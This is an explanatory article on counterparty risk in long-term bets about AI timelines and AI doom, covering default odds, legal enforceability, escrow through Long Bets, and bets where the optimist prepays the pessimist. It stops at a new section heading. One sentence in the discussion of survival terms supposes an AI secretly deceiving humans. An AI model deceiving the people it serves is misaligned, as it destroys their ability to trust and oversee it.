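# Counterparty risk in long-term bets on AI timelines and AI doom

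## How a long-term bet goes unpaid

People who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence sometimes bet on it. A timeline bet is about whether a stated AI capability or economic effect will appear by a given date. A doom bet is about whether AI will end humanity, or nearly do so, by a given date. Many of these bets are private agreements between two people, to be settled years later. In 2022, for example, Barnett and Besiroglu offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet against a claim that extremely dangerous AI systems were three to seven years off. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks.) Two people took the bet, and Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded in 2023.

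Counterparty risk is the chance that the other side of a bet does not pay what it owes. Default is the failure to pay a lost bet, whatever the cause. Both terms come from finance, where banks face the same problem on contracts that run for years. *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), a set of guidelines from the international bank regulators on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, defines counterparty risk as the risk that a counterparty defaults before the final settlement of a transaction's cash flows. The Committee's earlier *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) states that a default causes a loss only if the deal has a positive value to the other side at the time. Default on a bet therefore hurts only a bettor who has won.

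Suppose Anna bets Ben $1,000 at even odds that by the end of 2036 a robot on sale to the public will do all the cleaning in an ordinary home without supervision. They agree by email and no money changes hands. This is an honour bet, meaning that the winner has only the loser's word and reputation to rely on. No third party holds the stakes in escrow to release to the winner, and neither side has pledged an asset as collateral. Ten years later, one of them owes the other $1,000.

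### Why the money does not come

Ben may be dead by then. Whether his estate owes Anna anything depends on the law that governs the bet. An executor must normally pay a person's enforceable debts before the heirs receive anything, but a bet that the courts treat as void creates no debt, and an executor who paid it anyway might be liable to the heirs. Bettors can agree in advance on what happens if one of them dies. Under the terms that the economist Bryan Caplan published for his 2017 doom bet with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Caplan's heirs can collect, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if that heir has inherited more than $200 from him. Other bets lapse when a bettor dies. *Don't climate bet against the house* (Gavin, 2021) reviewed the wagers that climate scientists had made with people who doubted global warming, and a reader added another example. He and a Swedish blogger had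 bet on the temperature trend over four successive five-year periods, with the stakes rising each time. The blogger won the first bet and the reader won the second, but then the blogger died and the remaining two lapsed.

Ben may also be alive but unable to pay. Over ten years, a business can fail or an illness can use up someone's savings, and nobody can tell in 2026 what a friend's finances will be in 2036. Most people with a steady income could find $1,000, so insolvency matters more as the stakes rise.

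Forgetting may be the most common danger for a small bet. The two sides can also lose touch if an email account closes, or if they met through a blog and stop reading it. The first question about mechanics in *Long Term Bets* (jefftk, 2019) is "Will we both still be around?", and jefftk relies on a bare email agreement only with people he trusts and expects to stay in touch with. One reader of Caplan's announcement thought the value of that bet depended mainly on whether both men, or their estates, would remember and bother to settle in 2030, and he ranked this above interest rates and the chance of the world ending. A winner who keeps the date in a calendar can remind a loser who forgets, but only if the loser can still be reached.

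The two sides may also disagree about who won. Suppose that in 2036 a robot on sale cleans most homes well, but a remote operator takes over for a few minutes each week. Anna says she has won, Ben says the robot is still supervised, and both may be sincere. But a loser who doesn't want to pay can also use the ambiguity as an excuse, and the winner can't tell whether the objection is sincere. Disputes become more likely over time because the meaning of a bet's words and the institutions it depends on both change. In 2005 James Annan, a British climate modeller, agreed with his opponents to use figures from the US National Climatic Data Center. By the time the bet ended, the centre had a new name, as DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) noted. That change was harmless, but a bet tied to an AI benchmark is more fragile because the benchmark's makers can revise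 it or stop running it.

Annan's bet went wrong for a different reason. He had staked $10,000 against two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, that the years 2012 to 2017 would be warmer than 1998 to 2003, and they were. According to Waldman (2018), *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, Annan announced in October 2018 that he had won and that the Russians would not pay. Bashkirtsev proposed a new bet of $100,000 over another eight years, but Annan declined because he did not expect to be paid for that one either. In February 2021 the pair had still not paid and, according to Gavin, had not answered an email in two years. Neither replied to Waldman's questions, so the public account comes only from Annan and his colleagues. Annan wrote that this "settlement risk" had been the biggest uncertainty from the beginning. He had hoped that the two would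 value their professional reputations above the money.

Other losers have paid. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made the best-known long bet of this kind, on the prices of five metals. Ten years later, as Waldman recounts, Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. In a group bet for charity on whether 2011 to 2020 would be warmer than the decade before, Gavin found that some of the losers had paid, including the blogger at the centre of it, but many had not. These are the bets that people tell stories about, so they cannot be used to estimate a default rate. They show that default among educated people with public reputations is common enough to consider when pricing a bet.

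Refusal to pay also becomes more likely with time. A loser who has since left the field or quarrelled with the winner has less reason to pay.

### What default does to the odds

Let a winner be owed *b* for each 1 staked, so that *b* = 1 at even odds. Let *p* be Anna's probability of winning and *d* the probability that Ben defaults if he loses. Assume that Anna pays her own losses, and ignore interest. If she wins she can expect *b*(1 − *d*) on average, and if she loses she pays 1. She breaks even when

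*p* × *b*(1 − *d*) = 1 − *p*

and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability, the lowest chance of winning at which the bet is worth taking:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *b*(1 − *d*))

At even odds with no risk of default, Anna must put her chance of winning at 50% to break even. This rises to 52.6% when the chance of default, *d*, is 10%, and to 55.6% when *d* is 20%. At odds of nine to one, a 20% chance of default raises it from 10% to 12.2%. That is a smaller rise in percentage points, but in both cases the odds she must give herself of winning are multiplied by 1/(1 − *d*), which is 1.25 when *d* is 20%.

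The length of the bet affects *d*. If the loser has a constant chance *h* each year of dying, going broke, drifting away or otherwise becoming unable or unwilling to pay, then over *T* years *d* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Nobody knows the true rates, but the illustrative ones below show how quickly a modest yearly risk adds up.

| Yearly chance of becoming a non-payer | Break-even at even odds, 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
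|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| 2% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 5% | 56.4% | 62.5% | 73.6% |

The same calculation applies to Ben. If both intend to pay but each thinks the other has a 20% chance of defaulting, Anna needs to put the probability of the robot's arrival above 55.6% and Ben needs to put it below 44.4%. Two people at 54% and 46% disagree, but no even-odds bet suits them both. Changing the odds does not help, because any change that attracts one of them makes the terms worse for the other. Counterparty risk therefore prevents bets between people who disagree moderately, but still allows them between people who disagree a lot.

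The formula also depends on Anna paying if she loses. A bettor who does not intend to pay has a break-even probability of zero, because any chance of winning is worth having when they risk only their reputation. Gavin drew the same lesson from the climate bets. Once people make casual bets that they do not mean to honour, an offer to bet no longer distinguishes those who believe their own predictions from those who do not.

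### Default that arrives with the win

Anna should use the formula with Ben's chance of default if she wins, rather than his average chance of default. For bets on AI, the world where she wins may look very different from the one where she loses.

In finance, wrong-way risk is the risk that a counterparty is most likely to default when it owes the most. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision distinguishes two kinds. General wrong-way risk arises when counterparties' chances of default rise and fall with conditions across the market. Specific wrong-way risk arises when the nature of the deals with a particular counterparty means that it owes more when it is more likely to default.

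Suppose Anna bets Ben that a robot that can clean any home will reach the shops. Ben owns a house-cleaning company, so if Anna wins, he loses his business in the same year. Anna works for a robotics start-up and keeps her savings in its shares. If investment in AI collapses and the robot never appears, Ben wins, but Anna has lost her job and her savings. In both cases, the event that decides the bet is also likely to ruin the person who owes the money.

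Suppose Anna has a 30% chance of defaulting if the robot does not arrive, and a 2% chance if it does, when she owes nothing. Ben collects only if the robot does not arrive, so he should use 30% for *d*, which gives a break-even probability of 58.8%. If he instead used 16%, her average chance of default when the two outcomes are equally likely, he would get 54.3%, which is too low.

This pairing is probably common, because beliefs about AI guide careers and investments as well as bets. One commenter on Caplan's post suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk was tied to his devotion to the idea that AI threatens humanity. The extreme case is a doom bet settled in the ordinary way, since a pessimist who wins has nobody left to collect from. The link can also reduce the risk. Someone who holds AI shares and hedges by betting against rapid AI progress is an unusually safe counterparty, because they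 will lose the bet in just the world where the shares have made them rich.

### Whether a court will help

An unpaid creditor can usually sue. An unpaid bettor often cannot, and the classic demonstration is a wager about the shape of the earth.

In January 1870 John Hampden, who believed that the earth was flat, publicly offered to bet up to £500 that nobody could show him a curved stretch of water. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted. Each man deposited £500 (about £75,000 today, according to the Law Gazette) with J. H. Walsh, the editor of *The Field*. Under their written agreement, the bet would be cancelled if a death prevented a decision. Wallace set up a telescope and two markers at equal heights above a straight six-mile length of canal. The middle marker stood well above the line of sight to the far one, as it should on a globe. Hampden's referee agreed that the sketches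 of the view were accurate but still declared that Hampden had won. Walsh, as umpire, decided for Wallace. Hampden demanded his deposit back, Walsh paid Wallace anyway, and Hampden sued Walsh.

Hampden won his suit for the return of his stake in *Hampden v. Walsh*, which the Queen's Bench Division decided in January 1876. The judges held that the agreement was a wager and that an Act of 1845 made all wagers void. The same Act barred lawsuits over money deposited on a bet, but earlier courts had applied that bar only to winners who sued for their winnings. A loser could still recover his own stake if he withdrew his consent before the stakeholder paid out. The judgment quotes an earlier judge's opinion that a bet "ought to be a contract of honor", which the courts should leave alone.

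By Wallace's own account, he then had to pay the bill, because he had promised to cover any loss that Walsh suffered. He tried to offset it with £687 in damages and costs that a court had awarded him for Hampden's libel. But Hampden had made himself bankrupt and signed over his assets to his son-in-law. Under a settlement, Wallace paid £277, and £410 of the libel award remained due to him on paper. Counting the lawsuits and the libel prosecutions, he reckoned that winning had cost him considerably more than the £500 he won. Hampden had disputed the result, refused to pay and become insolvent, and escrow had not protected Wallace from any of these.

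The *Gambling Act 2005* repealed the 1845 rule and provides that a contract's connection with gambling "shall not prevent its enforcement". The change took effect in England, Wales and Scotland on 1 September 2007 and does not apply to bets made before then. Anna could therefore sue Ben in London, but she would have to show that they had made a contract, and a court might decide that two friends joking by email did not intend to be legally bound.

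Whether a court in the United States will enforce a bet depends on the state, and often it will not. Kelly's 2002 survey, *Caught in the Intersection Between Public Policy and Practicality*, found that most states without casinos still kept the core of the English Statute of Anne of 1710, which voided gambling debts. Nevada began letting licensed casinos collect such debts in 1983, but Card Player magazine notes that the reform did not extend to private parties.

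Whether a statute covers a bet on AI depends on its wording. New York's plainly does. The New York State Senate's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014) makes unlawful any bet on an "unknown or contingent event whatever", and a companion section, *Contracts on account of money or property wagered, bet or staked* (2014), voids the contract. The New Hampshire General Court's *Bets Void* covers bets on any question in which the parties have no interest beyond the wager itself. The West Virginia Legislature's *Gaming contracts void* covers money won at any game, sport, pastime or "wager". The Code of Virginia's *Gaming contracts void*, by contrast, covers bets at "any game, horse race, sport or pastime", and a lawyer could argue that a forecast about AI is none of these.

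Some of these laws undo bets that the loser has already paid. In New Hampshire, either party can recover what they handed over. The Connecticut General Assembly's annotated statutes cite cases that let a bettor reclaim money from a stakeholder. New York goes further than the judges did in Hampden's case. The loser can sue the winner or the stakeholder even after the stakeholder has paid out, under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Property staked may be recovered* (2014). Even where the law favors the winner, the sum is usually too small to be worth a lawsuit. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000 promised in a ten-year-old email, especially from someone in another country.

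## Securing timeline bets: escrow or reputation

Anna and Ben could have set up their bet more safely. For his own bets, jefftk chooses among three arrangements, depending on how much money is involved and how far he trusts the other person. With a close friend, an email is enough. For a larger sum or a less familiar opponent, both sides can pay into an investment account, and the winner takes the balance. This sets the money aside, but nobody can use it in the meantime, and the other person might still cheat or disappear. When there is very little trust, he recommends Long Bets, a service run since 2002 by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking.

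### How Long Bets works

In a 2001 email, Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, proposed Long Bets to its board as a simple holding service. The email appears in the foundation's *How Warren Buffett Won His Multi-Million Dollar Long Bet*. The foundation would hold both stakes, let them earn interest and contact the bettors as the date approached. If it could find only one bettor, that person would win by default, and if it could find neither, it would eventually keep the money. In the service that opened a year later, winners don't receive the money themselves; it goes to a charity they have chosen. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that this restriction keeps the service legal in the United States.

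Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a bet starts as a published prediction. The predictor pays $50, signs with a real name, and argues in writing why the subject matters and why the prediction will come true. The end date must be at least two years away. Anyone may then challenge the prediction with a counter-argument. If the predictor accepts the challenger and the foundation approves the bet, each side immediately pays a stake of at least $200, with the $50 fee counting towards the predictor's share. The odds are always even, and there are no partial wins. The stakes are formally donations to the foundation, so both bettors can deduct them from their taxes immediately, but neither gets the money back.

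The foundation puts the stakes in a long-term investment portfolio, the Farsight Fund. It takes half of the fund's growth to pay for the service and leaves the other half in the fund. If both bettors are alive on the end date and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise the foundation decides. Either way, the foundation then pays the stakes and the remaining growth to the winner's charity.

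This removes most of the dangers that Anna faced. Ben owes nothing more if he loses, so it doesn't matter whether he is dead, bankrupt or unwilling to pay by then. It also matters little if he has forgotten the bet, because the foundation keeps track of the date. A donation should also be harder to reclaim than the deposit that Hampden sued for, since the bettor has given the money away.

But the bettors now have to trust the foundation, which tells them that it "cannot legally guarantee" that the winnings will reach the chosen charity, though it has a strong motive to pay because the results are public. Gwern noted in 2017 that the foundation could collapse, embezzle the stakes or give a plainly wrong verdict, but he found that its finances looked healthy and that nobody had complained of a misjudgment in the nine or so bets that had ended by then. According to the Long Now Foundation's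 *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* (2020), the science writer John Horgan has since won a much longer bet, lasting 18 years, against the physicist Michio Kaku, who had expected a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020.

The oldest bet on the site, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), is a timeline bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a computer and with people, and tries to tell which is which. Mitchell Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, bet that no computer would pass, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. They put up $20,000 between them. Alan Turing left many details open when he proposed the test in 1950, so *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out a procedure. Three judges each spend two hours questioning the computer and two hours questioning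 each of three human volunteers. The judges also rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two volunteers.

The bet runs for 27 years, but the test would still go ahead if Kapor or Kurzweil died first, because the money is already in place and the rules provide for replacements. A committee of three chooses the judges and settles the details. The two men, or people they name, fill two of the seats and together pick the third member. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints whoever it thinks best represents the views in his original essay.

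### What the safety costs

Because the foundation keeps half of the growth, its share of the pot rises with the length of the bet. jefftk calculated the share for the minimum bet, $200 a side, over 30 years. He assumed 2% inflation and a 4% real return, or about 6% a year before inflation. In today's money, the foundation would collect $523, or 41% of the pot, and the winner's charity would collect $744. On the same assumptions, the foundation's share would be 22% after ten years, and it approaches half for very long bets.

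A bettor also gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose someone intends to give a sum to charity and can either stake it on Long Bets or invest it and donate the proceeds later. Gwern assumed that money in the foundation's fund would grow at 3% a year, which he thought optimistic, and that a stock index fund would return 7%. If the bettor has a probability *p* of winning a bet that lasts *t* years, then staking the money beats investing it only when

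2*p* × 1.03^*t* > 1.07^*t*

The factor of 2 reflects that the winner's charity gets both stakes. To break even, a bettor needs a 54% chance of winning a two-year bet and a 73% chance of winning a ten-year bet. Beyond about 18 years, even a certain win falls short, because earning 3% a year instead of 7% loses more than the opponent's stake adds.

jefftk (2019), the blogger who calculated the 41% fee, reached a milder answer in a later post, *Long Bets by Confidence Level*. The post assumes that money earns 7% both inside and outside the fund, and that the foundation takes its half only at the end. After a ten-year bet of $1,000 a side, the winner's charity would receive about $2,967, compared with about $1,967 if the bettor had invested the $1,000 for the charity instead. The difference is the opponent's original $1,000, which on these assumptions stays the same however long the bet runs,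 so someone who is sure to win always raises more for charity by betting than by investing.

| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed, Gwern's assumptions | Chance of winning needed, jefftk's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 58% |
| 10 years | 73% | 66% |
| 15 years | 89% | 73% |
| 20 years | impossible | 79% |
| 30 years | impossible | 88% |

The bettors' return depends heavily on when the foundation takes its half of the growth, which the rules don't specify. If it takes half every year, a fund that grows by 7% a year leaves only 3.5% for the bettors. On bets longer than about 21 years, even someone certain to win would then earn more by investing their stake at 7% themselves.

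This protection is expensive on either set of assumptions. In an honour bet at even odds, both sides keep their money invested until one has to pay. Over ten years, the default risk would have to reach about 49% before such a bet required the same 66% confidence as jefftk's version of Long Bets, and about 63% before it matched Gwern's figure. Few people would make an honour bet with someone that likely to default. The terms were even worse for Kapor and Kurzweil, whose bet ran for 27 years. Each would have needed to be 86% sure of winning on the milder assumptions, and no degree of confidence would have been enough on Gwern's.

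The Long Now Foundation presents Long Bets as a way for people to take personal responsibility for their opinions, and bettors who want that may care little about the return. But the site has attracted few people willing to bet on these terms. In February 2017, almost fifteen years after the launch, Gwern counted 29 registered bets, 20 of them still open. He looked for predictions that he expected to fail and offered to bet against them, but few or none of the predictors accepted. He blamed the compulsory even odds, the poor return and the neglect of the website. The open bets were worth about $1.04 million in total, or $41,800 without the one between Warren Buffett and Protégé Partners.

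The two sides in that bet invested the stakes themselves instead of using the foundation's fund, though the foundation published and judged the bet. Buffett, who ran the holding company Berkshire Hathaway, bet Protégé, a New York investment firm, that an S&P 500 index fund would beat a selection of hedge-fund portfolios over the ten years from 2008. As Buffett explained in *Warren Buffett’s 2017 Shareholder Letter*, each side paid $318,250 for US Treasury bonds that would be worth $500,000 when they matured in late 2017. Such bonds suit a bet because they can mature on the settlement date and their final value is known from the start. Gwern estimated that leaving the money with the foundation would have cost about $800,000.

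By 2012 interest rates had fallen so far that the bonds were worth almost $1 million. *Buffett pulls ahead in wager against hedge funds* (Loomis, 2013) reported that the two sides sold them and bought Berkshire shares. Because the shares could fall, Buffett guaranteed that the winning charity would get at least $1 million. This brought back some of the counterparty risk that the bonds had removed, since Protégé's charity now depended on a promise from Protégé's opponent. It was also a case of wrong-way risk, because a crash in Berkshire shares would have triggered the guarantee and shrunk Buffett's own fortune at the same time. The danger was negligible because Buffett was worth tens of billions of dollars, but ordinary bettors who copied the arrangement would have to take it seriously. The shares rose, Buffett won, and Girls Inc. of Omaha received $2,222,279.

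People with less money could also have one party hold the stakes and another judge the bet. jefftk suggested that a trusted friend could take both stakes, invest them and pass the full amount to the winner's charity, and he volunteered to do this. This costs almost nothing, but a friend is less likely than a foundation to be around in 30 years.

### A $300,000 bet without escrow

In August 2026 five people made a large bet on AI that the terms describe as "an honor commitment backed by reputation". Nobody has paid anything yet. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 on fast growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against it, at odds of 4:1. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest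 level it had reached by a year earlier. The comparison is with the peak so that an ordinary rebound from a recession doesn't count.

Long Bets could not have hosted this bet, because the odds are uneven and four of the five bettors want cash if they win. Private escrow would have locked up $300,000 for more than seven years, including $240,000 from Moll and Ho, who stand to win only $60,000. At the 4% real return that jefftk assumed, $240,000 would grow by about $82,000 over the period. If the escrow account only kept pace with inflation, Moll and Ho would therefore forgo more in returns than they hope to win, even if they were certain to win. An account invested in shares could avoid that loss, but it would still tie up money that all five can use without escrow. The terms protect the bettors from inflation, because payments are set in August 2026 dollars and rise with the US consumer price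 index.

This freedom brings default risk, which affects the fast-growth side more. Each member of that side can win $4 for every $1 at risk. By the break-even formula, they need to think explosive growth is at least 20% likely if they are sure of being paid, 25% if the chance of default is 25%, and 33% if it is 50%. Moll and Ho need to be at least 80% confident that growth will stay below the threshold if they are sure of being paid, or 84% if they expect a 25% chance of default. If everyone expected a 25% chance of default, nobody who put the probability of explosive growth between about 16% and 25% could sensibly take either side.

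Those default rates are probably too high for people who made the bet in public. If the yearly chance of default were 2%, the risk by early 2034 would be 14%, and the fast-growth side would need a 22.5% chance of winning to break even. That side may be able to collect sooner, because the bet settles as soon as the official figures show a qualifying quarter, whereas Moll and Ho can't collect before early 2034.

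The risk is also unevenly spread, because the agreement consists of three separate bets between pairs. MacAskill bet $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, who would pay it to a charity working on AI safety or on other threats to humanity's survival. Albanie and Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. If growth explodes, Ho alone will owe $200,000, five-sixths of the total, and if he can't pay, neither Albanie nor Cohen will get their winnings. If it doesn't, Ho faces less risk, because he will be owed $25,000 by each of two people who are unlikely to both go broke. Explosive growth might make Ho richer, since it would raise the value of many investments, or poorer, if AI took over his work and ended his career.

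The terms make no provision for the death of a bettor, although Caplan's much smaller bet did. The winners' main protection is that the bet is public. The five agreed it on X under their own names, and the terms are on Moll's website, so colleagues and readers would see if anyone refused to pay. James Annan had counted on similar pressure in his climate bet and never got his $10,000, but his opponents were two scientists in another country who could ignore his emails with little consequence. MacAskill's and Moll's livelihoods depend partly on being taken seriously by the kind of people who follow such bets.

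Earlier honour bets on AI offer a little evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a bet in 2022, and Barnett conceded it well before it was due because he thought they would probably lose. Conceding early settles who won and leaves less time for the loser to die or run out of money, though the loser still has to pay. Another bet, of $5,000 against $25,000 on whether there will be an AI crash, falls due at the end of 2026.

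Some people try to honor bets that the other party has forgotten. In Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* (2024), a blogger describes hearing from a man named Chris, who believed he had lost an old bet and wanted to send a bottle of wine. The blogger thanked him and said that a surprising number of people had reneged on such bets. While writing about the exchange, the blogger noticed a clause at the end of the terms that meant Chris owed him nothing.

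### When the data or the judge disappears

Escrow doesn't help if the bettors can't establish who won, even if the loser is honest and able to pay. The astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker had this problem with a Long Bet they made in 2017, for $400 in total. Rees predicted that an act of bioterror, or an accident with a comparable effect, would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. Covid-19 killed far more people than that, but it counts in Rees's favour only if it came from a laboratory.

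The deadline passed with the question unresolved. In 2022, according to Ridley, a friend of both men, they agreed on a new test. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Shortly before that deadline, Ridley checked the list and found no agency likely to do so. Most had expressed no view, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker told Ridley that he would probably win the bet, but that he also put the probability of a laboratory leak at 60%, which meant he thought Rees had more likely than not been right about the event.

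Rees and Pinker could have left the decision to their official judge, the Long Now Foundation. But in 2020, while the bet was still running, the foundation wrote that no such event had yet happened. If a judge comments on a bet before it ends, the loser has a reason to dispute the verdict.

The growth bet depends on a single data series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles GDP statistics, so the bettors agreed in advance how to handle several possible problems with it. If official statistics ever count AI systems as part of the population, the bet will still use the number of humans. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will rely on the agency's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions won't reopen a settled bet. A neutral arbiter will decide if the BEA abandons the series, which is plausible because statisticians might well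 have to change how they measure an economy that AI had transformed within a year.

The growth bettors have not named an arbiter and plan to choose one only if they need to. By then each side will know which ruling it wants, and two of the pairs will have $100,000 at stake, so they may not agree on an arbiter. Kapor and Kurzweil guarded against this kind of deadlock by letting the foundation appoint the third member of their committee if the other two cannot agree. The growth bettors could get similar protection by naming an arbiter and a substitute now, while none of them knows which side a dispute would favour.

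## Doom bets that pay the pessimist first

Escrow and reputation don't help with an ordinary doom bet, because a pessimist who wins will be dead and unable to collect. Suppose Anna bets Ben $1,000 that AI will kill everyone by 2036. She loses $1,000 if humanity survives and gains nothing if it doesn't, so no odds make the bet worth taking for her.

Ben can fix this by paying Anna at the start. She can spend the money before 2036, and if humanity is still here then, she pays him back more than she received. Caplan (2026) summarizes the arrangement in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." People have made at least four public bets of this kind on AI since 2017.

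### From gold payments to "uninsurance"

Yudkowsky described an early version in 2007 in *The Apocalypse Bet*. In his example, one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects this in 2030. The second gives the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value then, the payments reverse, and the first gives the second two ounces a year until 2030. The payments depend only on whether gold and contracts still have value, not on whether a plague or a hostile AI made them worthless. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in these contracts would show when people expected the apocalypse, but he gave up the idea after the economist Robin Hanson objected that it would mostly show interest rates.

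Yearly payments limit what the optimist can lose. In Yudkowsky's example, the optimist is down about ten ounces in 2020 but recovers them after five years of repayments, so a later default costs only the profit. Most of the later bets use a single payment in each direction, so if the pessimist defaults at the end, the optimist loses the entire repayment.

The economist Garett Jones proposed the single-payment version for Econlib in 2012 and called it "uninsurance". The pessimist collects money now, as an insurer does, but pays out only if the disaster doesn't happen. Jones thought an optimist who paid $1 today should be satisfied with a promise of $2 in twelve years if the pessimist put up collateral, but might want $4 without it. Those are returns of about 6% and 12% a year. An optimist who would accept $2 for certain should want $4 if the chance of default is 50%, so Jones was allowing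 for a lot of distrust. He told would-be sellers that their main obstacle was their "own trustworthiness".

Once the optimist has paid, the pessimist has no counterparty risk left. The optimist carries all of it until the bet ends.

### The four bets

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI that no human controls) has ended the world before 1 January 2030. That is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan wrote that he was mainly betting on real interest rates staying below that level. If the US consumer price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another index or ask a third party to decide. If Yudkowsky dies, his heir must pay if the inheritance exceeds $200, a threshold that doesn't rise with inflation, although the debt does.

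The next bet was about a hundred times larger. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal welfare over AI safety, made it with Greg Colbourn, an investor who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Grilo (2024) sets out the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. In January 2028 Colbourn must transfer €20,000 in real terms to Grilo or to an organisation that Grilo chooses. If Grilo has died, the money goes to the last organisation he named. When he published the terms, that was The Humane League, an animal charity. Colbourn had already been offering similar bets of up to $250,000 on X for nearly a year and said he had found one taker, for about $30.

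A third bet is worded as a conditional gift rather than a wager. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, bruce (2025) reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity Colbourn chose. In return, Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity bruce chose, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both in 2025 dollars.

Caplan announced the latest of the four in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026. He had paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. The other terms are the same as in 2017. Caplan pointed out that he would double his money in less than four years rather than thirteen, but he argued that pessimists should also like the bet better, because AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

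A reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement claimed to have made an earlier bet, paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky would owe the reader $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. As described, the bet has no end date, so Yudkowsky might never owe anything even if humanity lasts for centuries.

The four bets define survival differently. In both of Caplan's bets, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". One reader noted that Caplan would probably win even if AI started a nuclear war. He also wins if humans appear to be alive and well but an AI is secretly deceiving them, or if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, though he probably could not collect in that last case. Grilo's terms require payment if Colbourn or any of his heirs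 are alive at the end of 2027. Under the gift deed, Colbourn owes each payment only if more than a billion humans are alive on the payment date, so a catastrophe that killed nine-tenths of humanity would cancel his debt to bruce but not his debts to Grilo and Caplan.

In practice the stricter test may be worth little to the optimist, because the claim they give up under bruce's threshold would have been almost impossible to collect. After a disaster on that scale, the survivors probably couldn't find each other or make a bank transfer, and nobody would be calculating a price index.

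### How much default an optimist can accept

Suppose an optimist hands over 1 and is due to receive *R* in real terms after *T* years. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives until then, *d* the chance that the pessimist defaults if it does, and *r* the real yearly return that the optimist gives up. For an optimist who cares only about the average result, the bet is worth making when

*s*(1 − *d*)*R* ≥ (1 + *r*)^*T*

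The left side is the average repayment and the right side is what the money would otherwise have grown to. The condition is too strict if the alternative is a share fund, because shares would also be worthless after extinction, so *s* belongs on both sides and cancels out. The correction hardly matters for Grilo, who put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

Grilo compared the bet with his usual investment, a global stock fund, and assumed a real return of 5% a year. Over 3.67 years, money in the fund would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or about 1.20. Since *R* was 2, he needed to receive at least 60% of the repayment to match the fund. He expected 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn and what Colbourn had told him about his finances. Grilo calculated that the bet would add about €8,000 to his donations, which is 90% of €20,000 minus the €10,000 he had paid. After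 subtracting the €2,000 or so that the €10,000 would have earned in the fund, the gain is closer to €6,000.

The table applies the same 5% to all four bets.

| Bet | Optimist paid | Pessimist owes, in real terms | Real return if paid in full | Share that must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 on 1 January 2030 | 5.5% a year | 94% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% a year | 60% |
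| bruce–Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% a year | 74% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 on 1 January 2030 | 21% a year | 60% |

Caplan's first bet leaves very little room for default. If he could have earned 5% elsewhere, a default risk of more than about half a percent a year would make the bet a loss, and very few private borrowers are that reliable over thirteen years. If he could have earned only a real 2%, which seems closer to what he had in mind, he could have accepted a default risk of about 3% a year. Colbourn's creditors are much better protected because he agreed to pay much more per year.

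An optimist also can't know *r* in advance. If AI doesn't kill everyone but does make companies far more profitable, shares could easily return more than 5%, and the optimist would have done better to hold them. bruce suggested setting the repayment as an amount of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rather than a sum of money. This would protect the optimist from missing out on a boom, but it would increase what the pessimist owes and perhaps make default more likely.

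### Why the pessimist may have nothing left

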